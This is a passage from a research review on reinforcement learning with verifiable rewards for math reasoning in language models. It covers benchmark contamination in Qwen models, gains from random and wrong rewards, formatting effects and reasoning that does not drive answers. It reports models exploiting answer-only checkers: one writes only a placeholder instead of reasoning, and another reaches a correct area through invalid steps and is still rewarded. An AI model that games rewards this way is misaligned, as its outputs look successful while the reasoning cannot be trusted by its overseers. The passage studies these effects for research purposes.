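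RLVR could fail if it started too early in pre-training, before the model had learned the long method properly. The researchers saw the same general pattern in 8-billion-parameter Llama models that they had first fine-tuned on a mixture of short and long solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems.

In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues and Tsilivis and colleagues, the models within each comparison share a design and a size, and the researchers chose what differed in the training text. Differences in the final results can therefore be attributed to that text, at least for small models and artificial problems. The SAL correlation doesn't support that kind of conclusion. However, the researchers varied how much useful material the models saw, and that material was correct in all of the comparisons described so far.

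### Priming with reasoning behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used chosen reasoning habits, then briefly fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.2-3B on them before RLVR. Without this fine-tuning, the model had reached only about 30% on Countdown after RLVR. One set of solutions combined checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Other sets used backtracking alone or with one of the other habits.

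After this priming, Llama matched or exceeded the roughly 60% that Qwen-2.5-3B reached without it. Llama stayed at about 30 to 35% with the two controls, one empty and one with placeholder text as long as the real reasoning, so longer answers alone were not enough. When the priming solutions contained all four habits, RLVR strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two, as expected if only checking and backtracking made success in this game more likely.

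One condition used only solutions with wrong answers. Surprisingly, Llama did as well after RLVR as it did with correct solutions, as long as the wrong ones displayed the same habits. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that the habits matter more than correctness.

That conclusion is about correct answers, though, not sound steps. A Countdown solution can miss its target even if every statement in it is true. For example, one of the trained models wrote that 8 × 35 is 280, which is too high. A solution full of such remarks may still end with the wrong number. The wrong-answer condition didn't separately vary how many steps were valid, so it doesn't show whether invalid steps would have done harm.

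Priming on Countdown solutions might also have taught Llama something specific to that game. To check this, Gandhi and colleagues continued Llama's pre-training on general mathematical web text. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to select one set of documents with many of the habits and another with few, then to rewrite both sets as questions with reasoning and answers. Each set had 8.3 million tokens. After RLVR, the model trained on the set with many of the habits did about as well as Qwen, while the model trained on the other set improved little. Exposure to Qwen's writing can't by itself explain the difference, because Qwen-2.5-32B rewrote both sets. However, the documents may have differed in other ways, such as how hard their mathematics was.

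This is good evidence that habits of reasoning in the training text can cause a model to respond better to RLVR. It also suggests that a model's potential can still change after pre-training. Training on just 8.3 million tokens removed most of Llama's disadvantage on this game. That is less than a thousandth of the number of tokens Zhang and colleagues used to pre-train a model about thirty times smaller than Llama.

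A model may still need to learn some skills during pre-training. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports that correcting errors is a very different skill from error-free reasoning, and that a model may fail to acquire it through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added weights. Gandhi and colleagues found occasional checking and backtracking in ordinary mathematical web text, so Llama may have already weakly learned these habits before priming. Priming may then have strengthened them, which would be easier than teaching them from scratch.

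### Experiments that vary soundness

A direct test of the idea behind SAL would vary how sound a model's training material is, then test the model after RLVR. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) did this at the fine-tuning stage with the base version of OLMo-2-1B, in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They inserted errors into about 6,900 worked solutions to GSM8K problems. The errors were of kinds the model itself made, such as miscalculating, inventing a number or leaving out a step. A program carried each error through the rest of the solution.

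The researchers varied the type of error, its position, the share of faulty solutions, and whether the working, the final answer or both were wrong. These variations, plus a version with no errors, gave 361 set-ups. The average results below count a problem as solved if at least one of two sampled answers is correct.

| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning (%) | After RLVR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 43.6 | 60.7 |
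| All solutions faulty | 13.8 | About 60 |
| None | – | 35.0 |

Even the worst of the faulty set-ups finished less than 2 points below the model trained on correct solutions. Accuracy after fine-tuning barely correlated with accuracy after RLVR.

A model fine-tuned on eight three-line examples with wrong sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, scored 69.3% after RLVR. A model fine-tuned on eight similar examples with correct sums scored 60.9%. There is no obvious reason why wrong sums should help, so a gap this large suggests that results can vary considerably between runs. Misra and colleagues argue that fine-tuning teaches the layout of a solution and RLVR teaches the reasoning.

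These results are evidence against the explanation that RLVR reinforces whatever mixture of sound and unsound steps it starts from. Most of the inserted errors lead to a wrong answer, so attempts that contain them rarely earn a reward, and their task-advantage ratio is close to zero. The theorem suggests that this is why the damage was so easy to undo. RLVR should have trouble removing errors that often still lead to the right answer, but this experiment contained few of them.

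Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on such errors. When they rewarded correct steps as well as the final answer, first-attempt accuracy on problems with 15 to 20 operations rose by 4 to 5%, and the models made fewer structural errors. Rewarding only the answer had evidently left some invalid reasoning in place. However, this experiment changed whether RLVR rewarded sound reasoning, and used the same base model throughout.

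The recovery that Misra and colleagues observed also depended on accurate rewards. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the checker accepted wrong answers that the base model had produced. Because the model was already likely to give those answers, it earned much more reward than with correct labels, but its accuracy was worse.

Fine-tuning on faulty solutions is also a weak way to change what a model knows. OLMo had already learned arithmetic in pre-training, and a few passes through several thousand of these solutions may have changed what it wrote without removing its ability to tell good steps from bad. Measuring SAL or training an error probe before and after the corruption would show whether this happened. If the separation between good and bad steps had disappeared and RLVR still brought accuracy back to 60%, it would be hard to argue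 that RLVR depends on that separation.

The type of falsehood in pre-training data seems to matter a great deal. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models from scratch on text containing both correct and incorrect solutions to the same mathematical problems. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, compared with the 50% expected from copying the frequencies in the text. When the wrong solutions consistently followed a false rule, models of every size tested in the main experiments showed no preference for the correct ones.

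That is a problem for Wu and colleagues' opening premise that pre-training can enable a model to separate textbook knowledge from the claims of unreliable websites. Popular misconceptions are consistent, and a wrong formula copied across many sites is more like a false rule than random error. But Krestnikov measured what the models preferred after pre-training, not how well they reasoned after RLVR.

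The artificial word problems of Zhang and colleagues would suit an experiment that covers both pre-training and RLVR. Researchers could pre-train several copies of a model on the same correct solutions, plus a different amount of text for each copy that follows a consistent false rule. They could then measure how well each copy separates the true rule from the false one, and put all the copies through the same RLVR. To test the harder case, they would need a false rule that gives the right answer on some problems, so that the checker sometimes rewards it.

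## Memorised benchmarks and gains from wrong rewards

Qwen models may look like promising reasoners partly because they saw the test problems during pre-training. A model with this *contamination* can recall an answer without working it out, and RLVR may simply make it do so more often. If memory explains much of Qwen's lead, the match between SAL and accuracy may have little to do with soundness.

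### Completing problems from their opening words

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for contamination by having models complete truncated problems. (This Wu is not the one who developed SAL.) Given only the start of one MATH500 problem, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B reproduced the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question, about divisors.

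They also gave the models the first 60% of every problem in six benchmarks. The share of problems that each model completed word for word, in per cent, was:

| Benchmark | Problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
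| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two AIME rows are the best comparison, because the competition keeps the same format and the 2025 problems are newer than the models. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the difference for Qwen2.5-7B is just four problems, but the larger benchmarks show the same pattern.

Some endings are easy to guess. Given 80% of the text, each model completed 4% or 5% of the LiveMathBench problems, which are unlikely to have been in its training data. Llama completed 17.8% of the MATH500 problems given the same share, so either MATH500 has more predictable endings or Llama was trained on some of it too.

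But guessing can't explain the answers. Given only the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH500 correctly, although the missing text often contains information needed to solve the problem. Llama answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2% correctly and Llama 1%.

This is strong evidence that the Qwen2.5 models saw many MATH500 problems in training. It doesn't show how much of their accuracy depends on memorisation, because a model may have memorised a problem it could have solved anyway.

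### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found another reason to doubt Qwen's results. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH500, with five different rewards:

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
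| Wrong | The most common answer, using only problems where it was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

The coin-toss rewards contained no information about mathematics, but they produced a gain nearly three quarters as large as correct rewards did. This is a problem for the mechanism suggested for SAL, in which RLVR reinforces reliable steps because they appear in successful attempts. Random rewards don't favour successful attempts, so much of this model's improvement evidently didn't depend on favouring them.

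Random and wrong rewards didn't help two models from other families, OLMo2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. OLMo2-7B gained 15.5 points with correct rewards, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained at most 7.4 points under any reward. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both in the SAL sample, improved clearly with every reward except possibly the random one. Wu, Zhang and colleagues repeated the MATH500 experiment and also found that random and wrong rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

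The AIME results fit the idea that random and wrong rewards bring out memorised answers. On AIME 2024, each raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards did clearly better than the others, which changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Differences in difficulty between the two years could explain part of this.

### Reasoning in code

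Shao and colleagues proposed instead that the rewards made the model use a good method more often. Before RLVR, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers to MATH500 contained Python code. The model could not run the code, so it also wrote out the program's predicted output. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. After training with any of the spurious rewards, about 90% or more of its answers contained code.

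The model might have used code mainly on easier problems, so Shao and colleagues also changed how often it used code. Starting each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without training. The same words lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. In another experiment, they gave a reward only if the answer avoided Python. The format reward then stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the wrong-answer reward still worked as well as before on MATH500. Code therefore explains only part of the gains.

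Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, made nearly all of its gain on problems where it switched from code to ordinary language. It had used code in 92.2% of its answers, although it was right only 39.9% of the time with code and 61.5% without. RLVR seems to have helped this model, which is in the SAL sample, largely by changing how it presented its reasoning.

Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems. A memorised answer would then have been wrong, so the model must have been calculating something. But it stopped using code when they retold the problems with a different story, which suggests that its choice of method depends on familiar wording.

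Memory and method are hard to separate here because a model can also memorise the method. Wu, Zhang and colleagues found valid Python in some of Qwen's answers to truncated problems and suggest that the training data contained benchmark problems with worked solutions. A prompt that asks for Python could lead the model to use a general skill or help it recall a solution it has seen in Python.

### How a random reward can push a model

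Both groups used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. GRPO samples several answers to a problem and compares each answer's reward r with the average for the group:

$$\hat A=\frac{r-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Training makes answers with a positive Â more likely and answers with a negative Â less likely. If the rewards are random, Â averages zero for every answer, so these changes should cancel out.

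They don't cancel exactly, because GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move before the model samples new answers. Let R be the token's new probability divided by its old one. If R rises above 1 + ε, a positive Â can no longer push it up, but a negative one can still push it down. If R falls below 1 − ε, a negative Â can no longer push it down, but a positive one can still push it up. Researchers call this limit *clipping*. With random rewards, the average push on the token is proportional to

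$$G(R)=\begin{cases}+\mu, & R<1-\epsilon\\ 0, & 1-\epsilon\le R\le 1+\epsilon\\ -\mu, & R>1+\epsilon\end{cases}$$

where μ is positive.

With ε = 0.2, clipping pushes down the probability of a token that starts at 0.02 once it passes 0.024. For a token that starts at 0.85, the threshold is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Likely tokens can therefore become more likely without being pushed back down. Shao and colleagues conclude that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to write. This helps Qwen2.5-Math-7B because its usual method is good.

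Shao and colleagues tested whether clipping explains the gains by turning it off in three ways. In the main comparison, none of these runs improved reliably over 650 steps. In repeated runs, removing clipping from the code made training very unstable, but some runs still reached high accuracy. Clipping seems to be one cause of the gains, but random drift can apparently produce them too. Their February 2026 revision gave clipping more weight and made reasoning in code a case study.

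*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also describes clipped training with random rewards as mainly changing entropy, or how spread out the model's choices are. Its training problems don't appear among the listed sources for Qwen2.5-Math, so the gains are unlikely to come from memory of those problems, though they could still come from memory of the test problems.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues use the same mathematics to argue that the gains come from memorisation. They say memorised answers consist of likely tokens, so clipping favours them. But the tokens in routine algebra can also be likely, whether or not the model has seen the problem. The clipping argument explains how a random reward can strengthen behaviour the model already has, but it doesn't show whether that behaviour is recall or reasoning.

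### Rewards on fresh arithmetic

To remove memory as a factor, Wu, Zhang and colleagues had a program generate arithmetic problems with 1 to 20 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The numbers were integers from 0 to 100 and fractions, squares and cubes made from them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 5-step and 10-step problems, using 700 for training and 300 for testing.

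The answers often had many decimal places, so an ordinary right-or-wrong reward would almost always have been zero. They instead rewarded an answer a by how close it came to the correct value b:

$$r=1-0.5\min(|a-b|,1)-0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},1\right)$$

In this formula, the small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 8,586, an answer of 8,587 would get about 0.5.

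With this reward, Qwen improved steadily and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable improvement. Reversing the reward, so that accurate answers scored worst, quickly ruined performance. Spurious rewards produced small gains on 5-step problems, which the researchers attribute to learning the answer format, but these gains faded on 10-step problems.

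Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that spurious rewards work on MATH500 mainly because of contamination, and not mainly because Qwen is strong in mathematics. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second. Their arithmetic problems are new, but they also differ from MATH500 in almost every other way. A long arithmetic expression leaves little choice of method, whereas a word problem can be much easier with one method than another. If spurious rewards mainly change the model's choice of method, they could help on new word problems and still fail on arithmetic.

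LiveMathBench is a closer match because it contains new problems of a more familiar kind. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved only slightly on it after training with spurious rewards. The model improved on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, and the researchers think it may have learned to lay out its solutions better. The small gain on these new problems makes memory a more likely explanation for the much larger gains on MATH500.

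### Looking for memory inside the model

Yan and colleagues then looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the source of these gains. As it trained on wrong rewards, the model assigned increasing probability to the correct answers to MATH500 problems, while its perplexity on the full text got worse. In Llama and OLMo, both measures got worse. Yan and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign that Qwen takes a shortcut from a familiar prompt to a stored answer.

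To locate the shortcut, they compared "leaked" problems, which the model got wrong before RLVR and right afterwards, with stable ones. They traced the shortcut to layers 18 to 20, mainly to the feed-forward blocks, the parts of each layer that process one token at a time. Restoring the pre-RLVR weights of those blocks lowered accuracy on the leaked MATH500 problems from 98% to 86%, but hardly changed accuracy on stable problems or on LiveMathBench.

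However, the label "leaked" is doubtful. By definition, the model before RLVR got the leaked problems wrong, yet in this test it solved 78% of those from MATH500. Yan and colleagues treat that 78% as contamination that was there from the start. Another possibility is that the model could usually solve these problems and failed on its first attempt by chance.

They chose Minerva Math because accuracy on it changed so much under spurious rewards, and they also treat it as contaminated. But the Qwen models in the truncation test could complete only one of its 272 problems. A large gain on Minerva Math isn't enough by itself to show that the model remembered the answers, since the study was meant to find out what caused such gains.

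The trained weights in layers 18 to 22 didn't produce any of the gain on the leaked Minerva problems by themselves, though they may be necessary for some of it. The full model solved 50% of these problems before RLVR and 88% after. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in those layers and restored the original weights in the rest, the model solved 46%.

Yan and colleagues got better evidence from a more selective experiment. They trained a probe at layer 19 to detect leaked problems, and weakened 50 neurons only when the probe gave a high score. Among 128 MATH500 problems that the model had learned to solve, the probe triggered the intervention on 79, and the model then got 19 wrong. On 330 problems from four newer or less familiar benchmarks, the probe triggered it only three times.

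That result suggests that some gains on MATH500 depend on a signal that is rare elsewhere. But the intervention left 109 of the 128 gains intact, so it doesn't support the view that memory explains all of Qwen's improvement, although it was mild and may have missed some recall. The probe may also have learned to recognise the style of MATH500 problems rather than the model's memory of them.

### How memorisation could produce the SAL result

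The SAL study used many of the same problems. Wu, Pan and colleagues trained their SAEs on each model's solutions to a collection that included GSM8K, problems from the AMC and mathematical olympiads, and all of MATH, which contains MATH500. The rule counts also came from MATH, and MATH500 is one of the tests that SAL is supposed to predict. Four of the seven models are from the Qwen family.

A model that has memorised many published solutions to MATH problems will tend to reproduce their regularities when it writes its own. "Solve for x" will often come with "divide both sides", and the text will probably stop at the answer. Related patterns will then occur together more often than unrelated ones, which would separate strict rules from noise and raise SAL. A model that has memorised less may repeat itself or continue into another problem, which mixes related and unrelated patterns.

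The same memory would raise accuracy on MATH500 before and after RLVR. SAL and accuracy would then both depend on what the model had memorised, so SAL would predict accuracy even if the model couldn't distinguish sound rules from unsound ones.

Memorisation could also explain why SAL rises with size within the Qwen family. Shao and colleagues found that smaller models gained less from spurious rewards, and suggest that larger models retain more from pre-training. Yan and colleagues found weaker signs of leakage in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B than in the 7-billion-parameter version. If the ordinary Qwen models follow the same pattern, the larger ones would remember more solutions and therefore have a higher SAL. Nobody has yet reported testing this explanation on the SAL models.

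A model can also see test problems during RLVR. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, found that a model's answers become more alike on problems it has trained on. They used this to detect training problems by sampling several answers to each problem and measuring how many edits separate the most similar ones. The method had an average AUROC of 0.70 across eight models, and 0.76 on a 32-billion-parameter model trained by Zeng and colleagues. For the public models, many of the unseen problems came from hard competitions, so the method may partly detect difficulty. A similar test on the trained versions of the SAL models could still help detect exposure that testing the base models would miss.

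### What memorisation leaves unexplained

The amount of memorisation found so far seems too small to explain the gap between Qwen and Llama. Suppose Qwen2.5-7B solved every problem whose text it could complete from the first 60%, and would have failed all of them without memory. Counting those problems as failures would lower its accuracy by 21.2 points on MATH500, 33.7 on AMC, 13.3 on AIME 2024 and 0.4 on Minerva Math. If the other two tests contained no memorised problems, its six-test average after RLVR would fall from 55.2% to about 44%, still twice Llama's 22.0%.

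This is only a rough estimate. GSM8K and OlympiadBench may be contaminated too, and the AMC problems in the two studies may not be the same. A model can also memorise how to solve a problem without being able to reproduce its wording. But the estimate is harsh in assuming that Qwen couldn't have solved any of the memorised problems by reasoning.

Other comparisons are also evidence against a simple memory explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed more than twice as many MATH500 problems as Qwen2.5-7B, yet Zeng and colleagues found it slightly less accurate on MATH500 before RLVR. SAL predicts the order of the models on Minerva Math about as well as on the other tests, even though Qwen shows almost no sign of having memorised that benchmark.

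Qwen also responds well to training on problems it can't have memorised. When trained with correct rewards on the fresh arithmetic, Qwen2.5-Math-7B surpassed the best of its 16 earlier attempts, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never surpassed the best of its own. Qwen also did better than Llama on Countdown in the experiment by Gandhi and colleagues. These results suggest that Qwen has useful mathematical abilities besides memory, though they don't show that it distinguishes sound rules from unsound ones.

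DeepSeek-Math has higher SAL and higher accuracy after RLVR than Llama and Mistral. Contamination in Qwen can't explain this, because DeepSeek-Math comes from another company. But it is a specialised mathematics model, so it may have been trained on many of the same problems. The evidence from outside the Qwen family also depends largely on this one model, because Llama and Mistral have almost the same SAL.

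Giving truncated MATH problems to DeepSeek-Math and Mistral would help test whether memorisation explains the differences in SAL. If DeepSeek-Math completed about as few as Llama does, its higher SAL probably wouldn't be due to memory of MATH. If it completed more than Llama but fewer than Qwen2.5-7B, ranking the models of similar size by memorisation would give much the same order as ranking them by SAL.

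### Separating memory from soundness

The clearest test would measure SAL and final accuracy on problems that none of the seven models could have seen. Each model would write solutions, and researchers would count the same labelled rules in them. They could then compare the new SAL scores with the accuracy of Zeng and colleagues' released trained models on a separate set of new problems. If memory caused the original result, Qwen's SAL should fall towards Llama's, and the scores should predict accuracy much less well. If the separation reflects something more general, most of the difference between the models should remain.

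The new problems would have to match MATH in subject, style and difficulty, since SAL might fall on harder problems for reasons unrelated to memory. One way to get a close match is to change the numbers in existing MATH problems and recompute the answers. This would prevent the model from recalling an answer, though it could still recall a method.

An easier check would use existing problems. If Qwen2.5-7B can complete about a fifth of all MATH problems, as it can for MATH500, then it would have memorised about 700 of the 3,267 problems used to count the rules. Researchers could compare SAL on those problems with SAL on an equal number that it can't complete, matched for subject, difficulty and length. A much higher score on the memorised problems would suggest that memorisation inflates SAL, while similar scores would count against that explanation.

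*Spurious Rewards* recommends including random rewards as a baseline in RLVR studies, and they could provide another control for SAL. Researchers could train all seven models once with correct rewards and once with random ones, then test how well SAL predicts the extra accuracy from correct rewards. If high-SAL models gained more than the others from random rewards, but correct rewards added no more accuracy for them than for the others, SAL would be tracking habits that almost any training can bring out. The proposed link between sound steps and successful attempts predicts that correct rewards would add more accuracy in high-SAL models.

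## Prompt templates, formatting and gains without better reasoning

Besides reasoning and memory, answer formatting can also raise a benchmark score. A program usually extracts the final answer from a model's text, so accuracy can rise just because the model has learned to put the answer where the program can extract it. Base models also differ in how they format answers before any reinforcement learning. Format could therefore explain part of the gain from RLVR and some of the differences between base models.

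### A correct answer that scores zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a common arrangement in which the model must give its final answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that a simple program can check it. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example of how this can go wrong. A multiple-choice question asks for Anna's average speed over 100 metres. Qwen2.5-7B, before any reinforcement learning, ends with a plain sentence giving option B, 5 m/s. The version that Zeng and colleagues trained with RLVR ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but a program that reads only boxes gives the base model 0 and the trained model 1.

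On 500 questions from the same science test, ARC-Challenge, the box-reading program measures a gain of 30.6 points from RLVR. A program that accepts a clearly stated answer in either form measures a gain of 9.8 points on the same outputs. Even that is probably too high, because the second program still missed some of the base model's answers. When language models read the responses to 80 of the questions instead, the base model and the RLVR-trained model each had 90% right.

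Lyu repeated the comparison on three multiple-choice tests with four pairs of base and trained models, all with about seven billion parameters. Two of the base models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, are in the SAL sample. Where there was a clear gain under the usual scoring programs, it averaged 22.5 points, compared with only 4.0 under the more tolerant program. By this measure, 82% of the reported gain came from a change of format. The share was 77% when language models read the answers instead.

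The percentage depends on the scoring program, and was only 56% for one that also looks for letters in the text. Lyu didn't reproduce the scoring that Zeng and colleagues used, so 82% is not an estimate of how much of their published gains came from format. The result is still a good reason to check the format before concluding that training in mathematics has improved a model's reasoning in other subjects.

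### One model under different prompts

Researchers often put a question inside a *template*, fixed text with instructions for how to respond. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 MATH questions with and without templates. Without a template, the Qwen2.5 models tried to answer every question. Llama-3.1-8B and the two DeepSeek models answered more often when a template presented the question as part of a conversation.

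Liu and colleagues compare accuracy across templates only for two Qwen2.5-Math models. The results, in per cent, were:

| Prompt | 1.5B, MATH500 | 1.5B, five-test average | 7B, MATH500 | 7B, five-test average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 61.8 | 33.1 | 69.0 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 19.7 | 61.6 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 33.0 | 24.2 | 50.6 | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 template | 21.2 | 7.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

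(The average of 38.2 is correct only if the model scored 20% on AIME 2024. The paper prints 0.2, apparently as a fraction.)

Each column uses the same weights, so the differences within it come entirely from the prompt. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-Math was pre-trained on questions followed directly by their answers, which would make a question on its own the prompt closest to its training data.

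The choice of prompt can greatly change the apparent gain from RLVR. An earlier model that Zeng and colleagues trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 46.6% on the five tests. That is 20.1 points above the base model prompted with the Qwen-Math template, but only 8.4 points above the base model given the question alone.

Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model with each template. Given suitable training problems, every version reached an average of about 40%, a gain of about 32 points with the DeepSeek-R1 template and about 7 with the question alone. They conclude that a poorly matched template destroys an ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

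Final accuracy varied much less than the gain, which strengthens the case for SAL, because SAL is meant to predict final accuracy. The finding also casts some doubt on the rival predictor, MATH500 accuracy before RLVR. Llama-3.1-8B and the smallest Qwen model differ by only 2.2 points on that measure, and the two largest Qwen models by 0.8, so a different prompt could easily reverse the order of either pair. MATH500's slight advantage over SAL may therefore depend on how Zeng and colleagues prompted the base models.

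### Weak baselines and rewards for format

In an essay from May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. They found that most of the papers reported lower scores for the base models than the models' developers or standardised evaluations did. In several cases, the score reported for the trained model was lower than the base model's score in those other evaluations.

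Shao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH500 before training, while the evaluation that Chandak and colleagues prefer gives 64.3%. Adding the reported gains to 49.4% gives 78.5% after training with correct rewards, 70.8% with random rewards and 63.2% with format rewards, which are given for putting any answer in a box. Compared with 64.3%, the model's score rose about 14 points with correct rewards and 6.5 with random rewards, and fell about 1 point with format rewards.

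This comparison is not entirely fair. When the essay appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, a reader pointed out that a better evaluation might raise the trained models' scores too. The authors agreed that re-testing all the models the same way would be best, but said the papers had not released the trained models. Their main point doesn't depend on the exact numbers. If a better prompt or sampling setting raises accuracy as much as training does, the gain from training isn't evidence of better reasoning.

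Results from rewarding format alone support this explanation for some models. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B whenever the checker could read its answer, right or wrong. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by about 29%, which apparently means percentage points. Liu and colleagues found that removing the Qwen-Math template raised the same model's accuracy by 28.8 points without any training. The two papers may have used different settings, but the format reward could mostly have restored accuracy that the model had lost because of a template.

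Correct rewards still produced a larger improvement. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that a format reward and a correctness reward gave almost the same results for the first 15 training steps. The paper attributes about 85% of the improvement in that phase to format. After that, the model trained only on format barely improved, even after 100 steps, while the model trained on correctness kept improving.

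### Better accuracy without useful reasoning

The reasoning a model writes before its answers may contribute little, even when more of those answers are right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured this in two ways in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*.

*Causal Importance of Reasoning* (CIR) measures how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning off after k of its T tokens and make the model answer immediately. They then compare p_k, the probability of the model's original answer at that point, with p_T, its probability after the full reasoning:

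$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which SAL also uses. Here it compares two yes-or-no distributions, where "yes" means the model gives its original answer. If the probability of that answer is 0.9 throughout the reasoning, CIR is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first 80% of the reasoning and 0.9 for the rest, CIR is 0.8 × 0.531, or about 0.42 bits.

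*Sufficiency of Reasoning* (SR) measures whether the written reasoning is enough to determine an answer. The researchers remove the answer from the reasoning, then ask another model to follow what remains to a conclusion, once with the original question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the two conclusions match.

Yu and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises with automatic checkers. RLVR generally improved accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model's answer was effectively fixed before it wrote any reasoning. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

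To check whether the reasoning was needed, they trained other copies of the model to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, these copies were about 5 points more accurate on average than the models trained to reason. On the remaining tasks, the models trained to reason were 18 points more accurate. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle eventually wrote only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its prompt.

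Accuracy after RLVR therefore does not always measure reasoning, although the SAL study uses it that way. The problem seems smaller in mathematics. On the hardest level of MATH, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

But neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. Yu and colleagues print the trained model's solution to a problem about the area between y = |x| and y = −|x| + 3. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), so its area is 4.5. The solution instead describes a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A program that checks only the final answer would reward this solution.

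A little fine-tuning before RLVR made the reasoning matter more. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had ended close to zero, Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked reasoning from a stronger model, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, CIR reached about 0.4 and SR about 0.65 after RLVR. Without any examples, both stayed below 0.1. Final accuracy was also higher in the runs with more examples, at roughly 50% to 63% instead of about 30%. So for these tasks, pre-training alone did not determine the outcome of RLVR.

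### How format could affect SAL

Format remains a problem when looking at activations instead of answers. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Dontsov, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) studied a Qwen *process reward model*, which scores each step of a solution. It helped ordinary math models choose better steps, but it didn't help models that write long reasoning, and it sometimes made them less accurate.

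To find out why, the researchers trained SAEs on the reward model and looked for features that fired much more strongly on text from the reasoning models than on ordinary solutions. They found 50 in the layer they examined. Ten responded to mathematical content or the structure of a mathematical discussion, and the other 40 responded to whitespace, special characters and other details of presentation.

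The 80% applies only to features that Dontsov and colleagues selected because they distinguish two kinds of text, not to all of the SAE's 32,768 features. If the texts have different layouts, that selection favours features for formatting. A reward model also serves a different purpose from a base model. Lyu describes related evidence from Du and colleagues, who tracked a single SAE's features through reinforcement learning and found that training mainly strengthened those for formatting, such as the marks around an answer.

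SAL could have the same problem. Wu, Pan and colleagues measured it on solutions that each base model wrote itself, and several of their example features are typesetting symbols or stock phrases. A model that writes tidier solutions could therefore score higher even if the models do not differ in how they treat sound and unsound rules.

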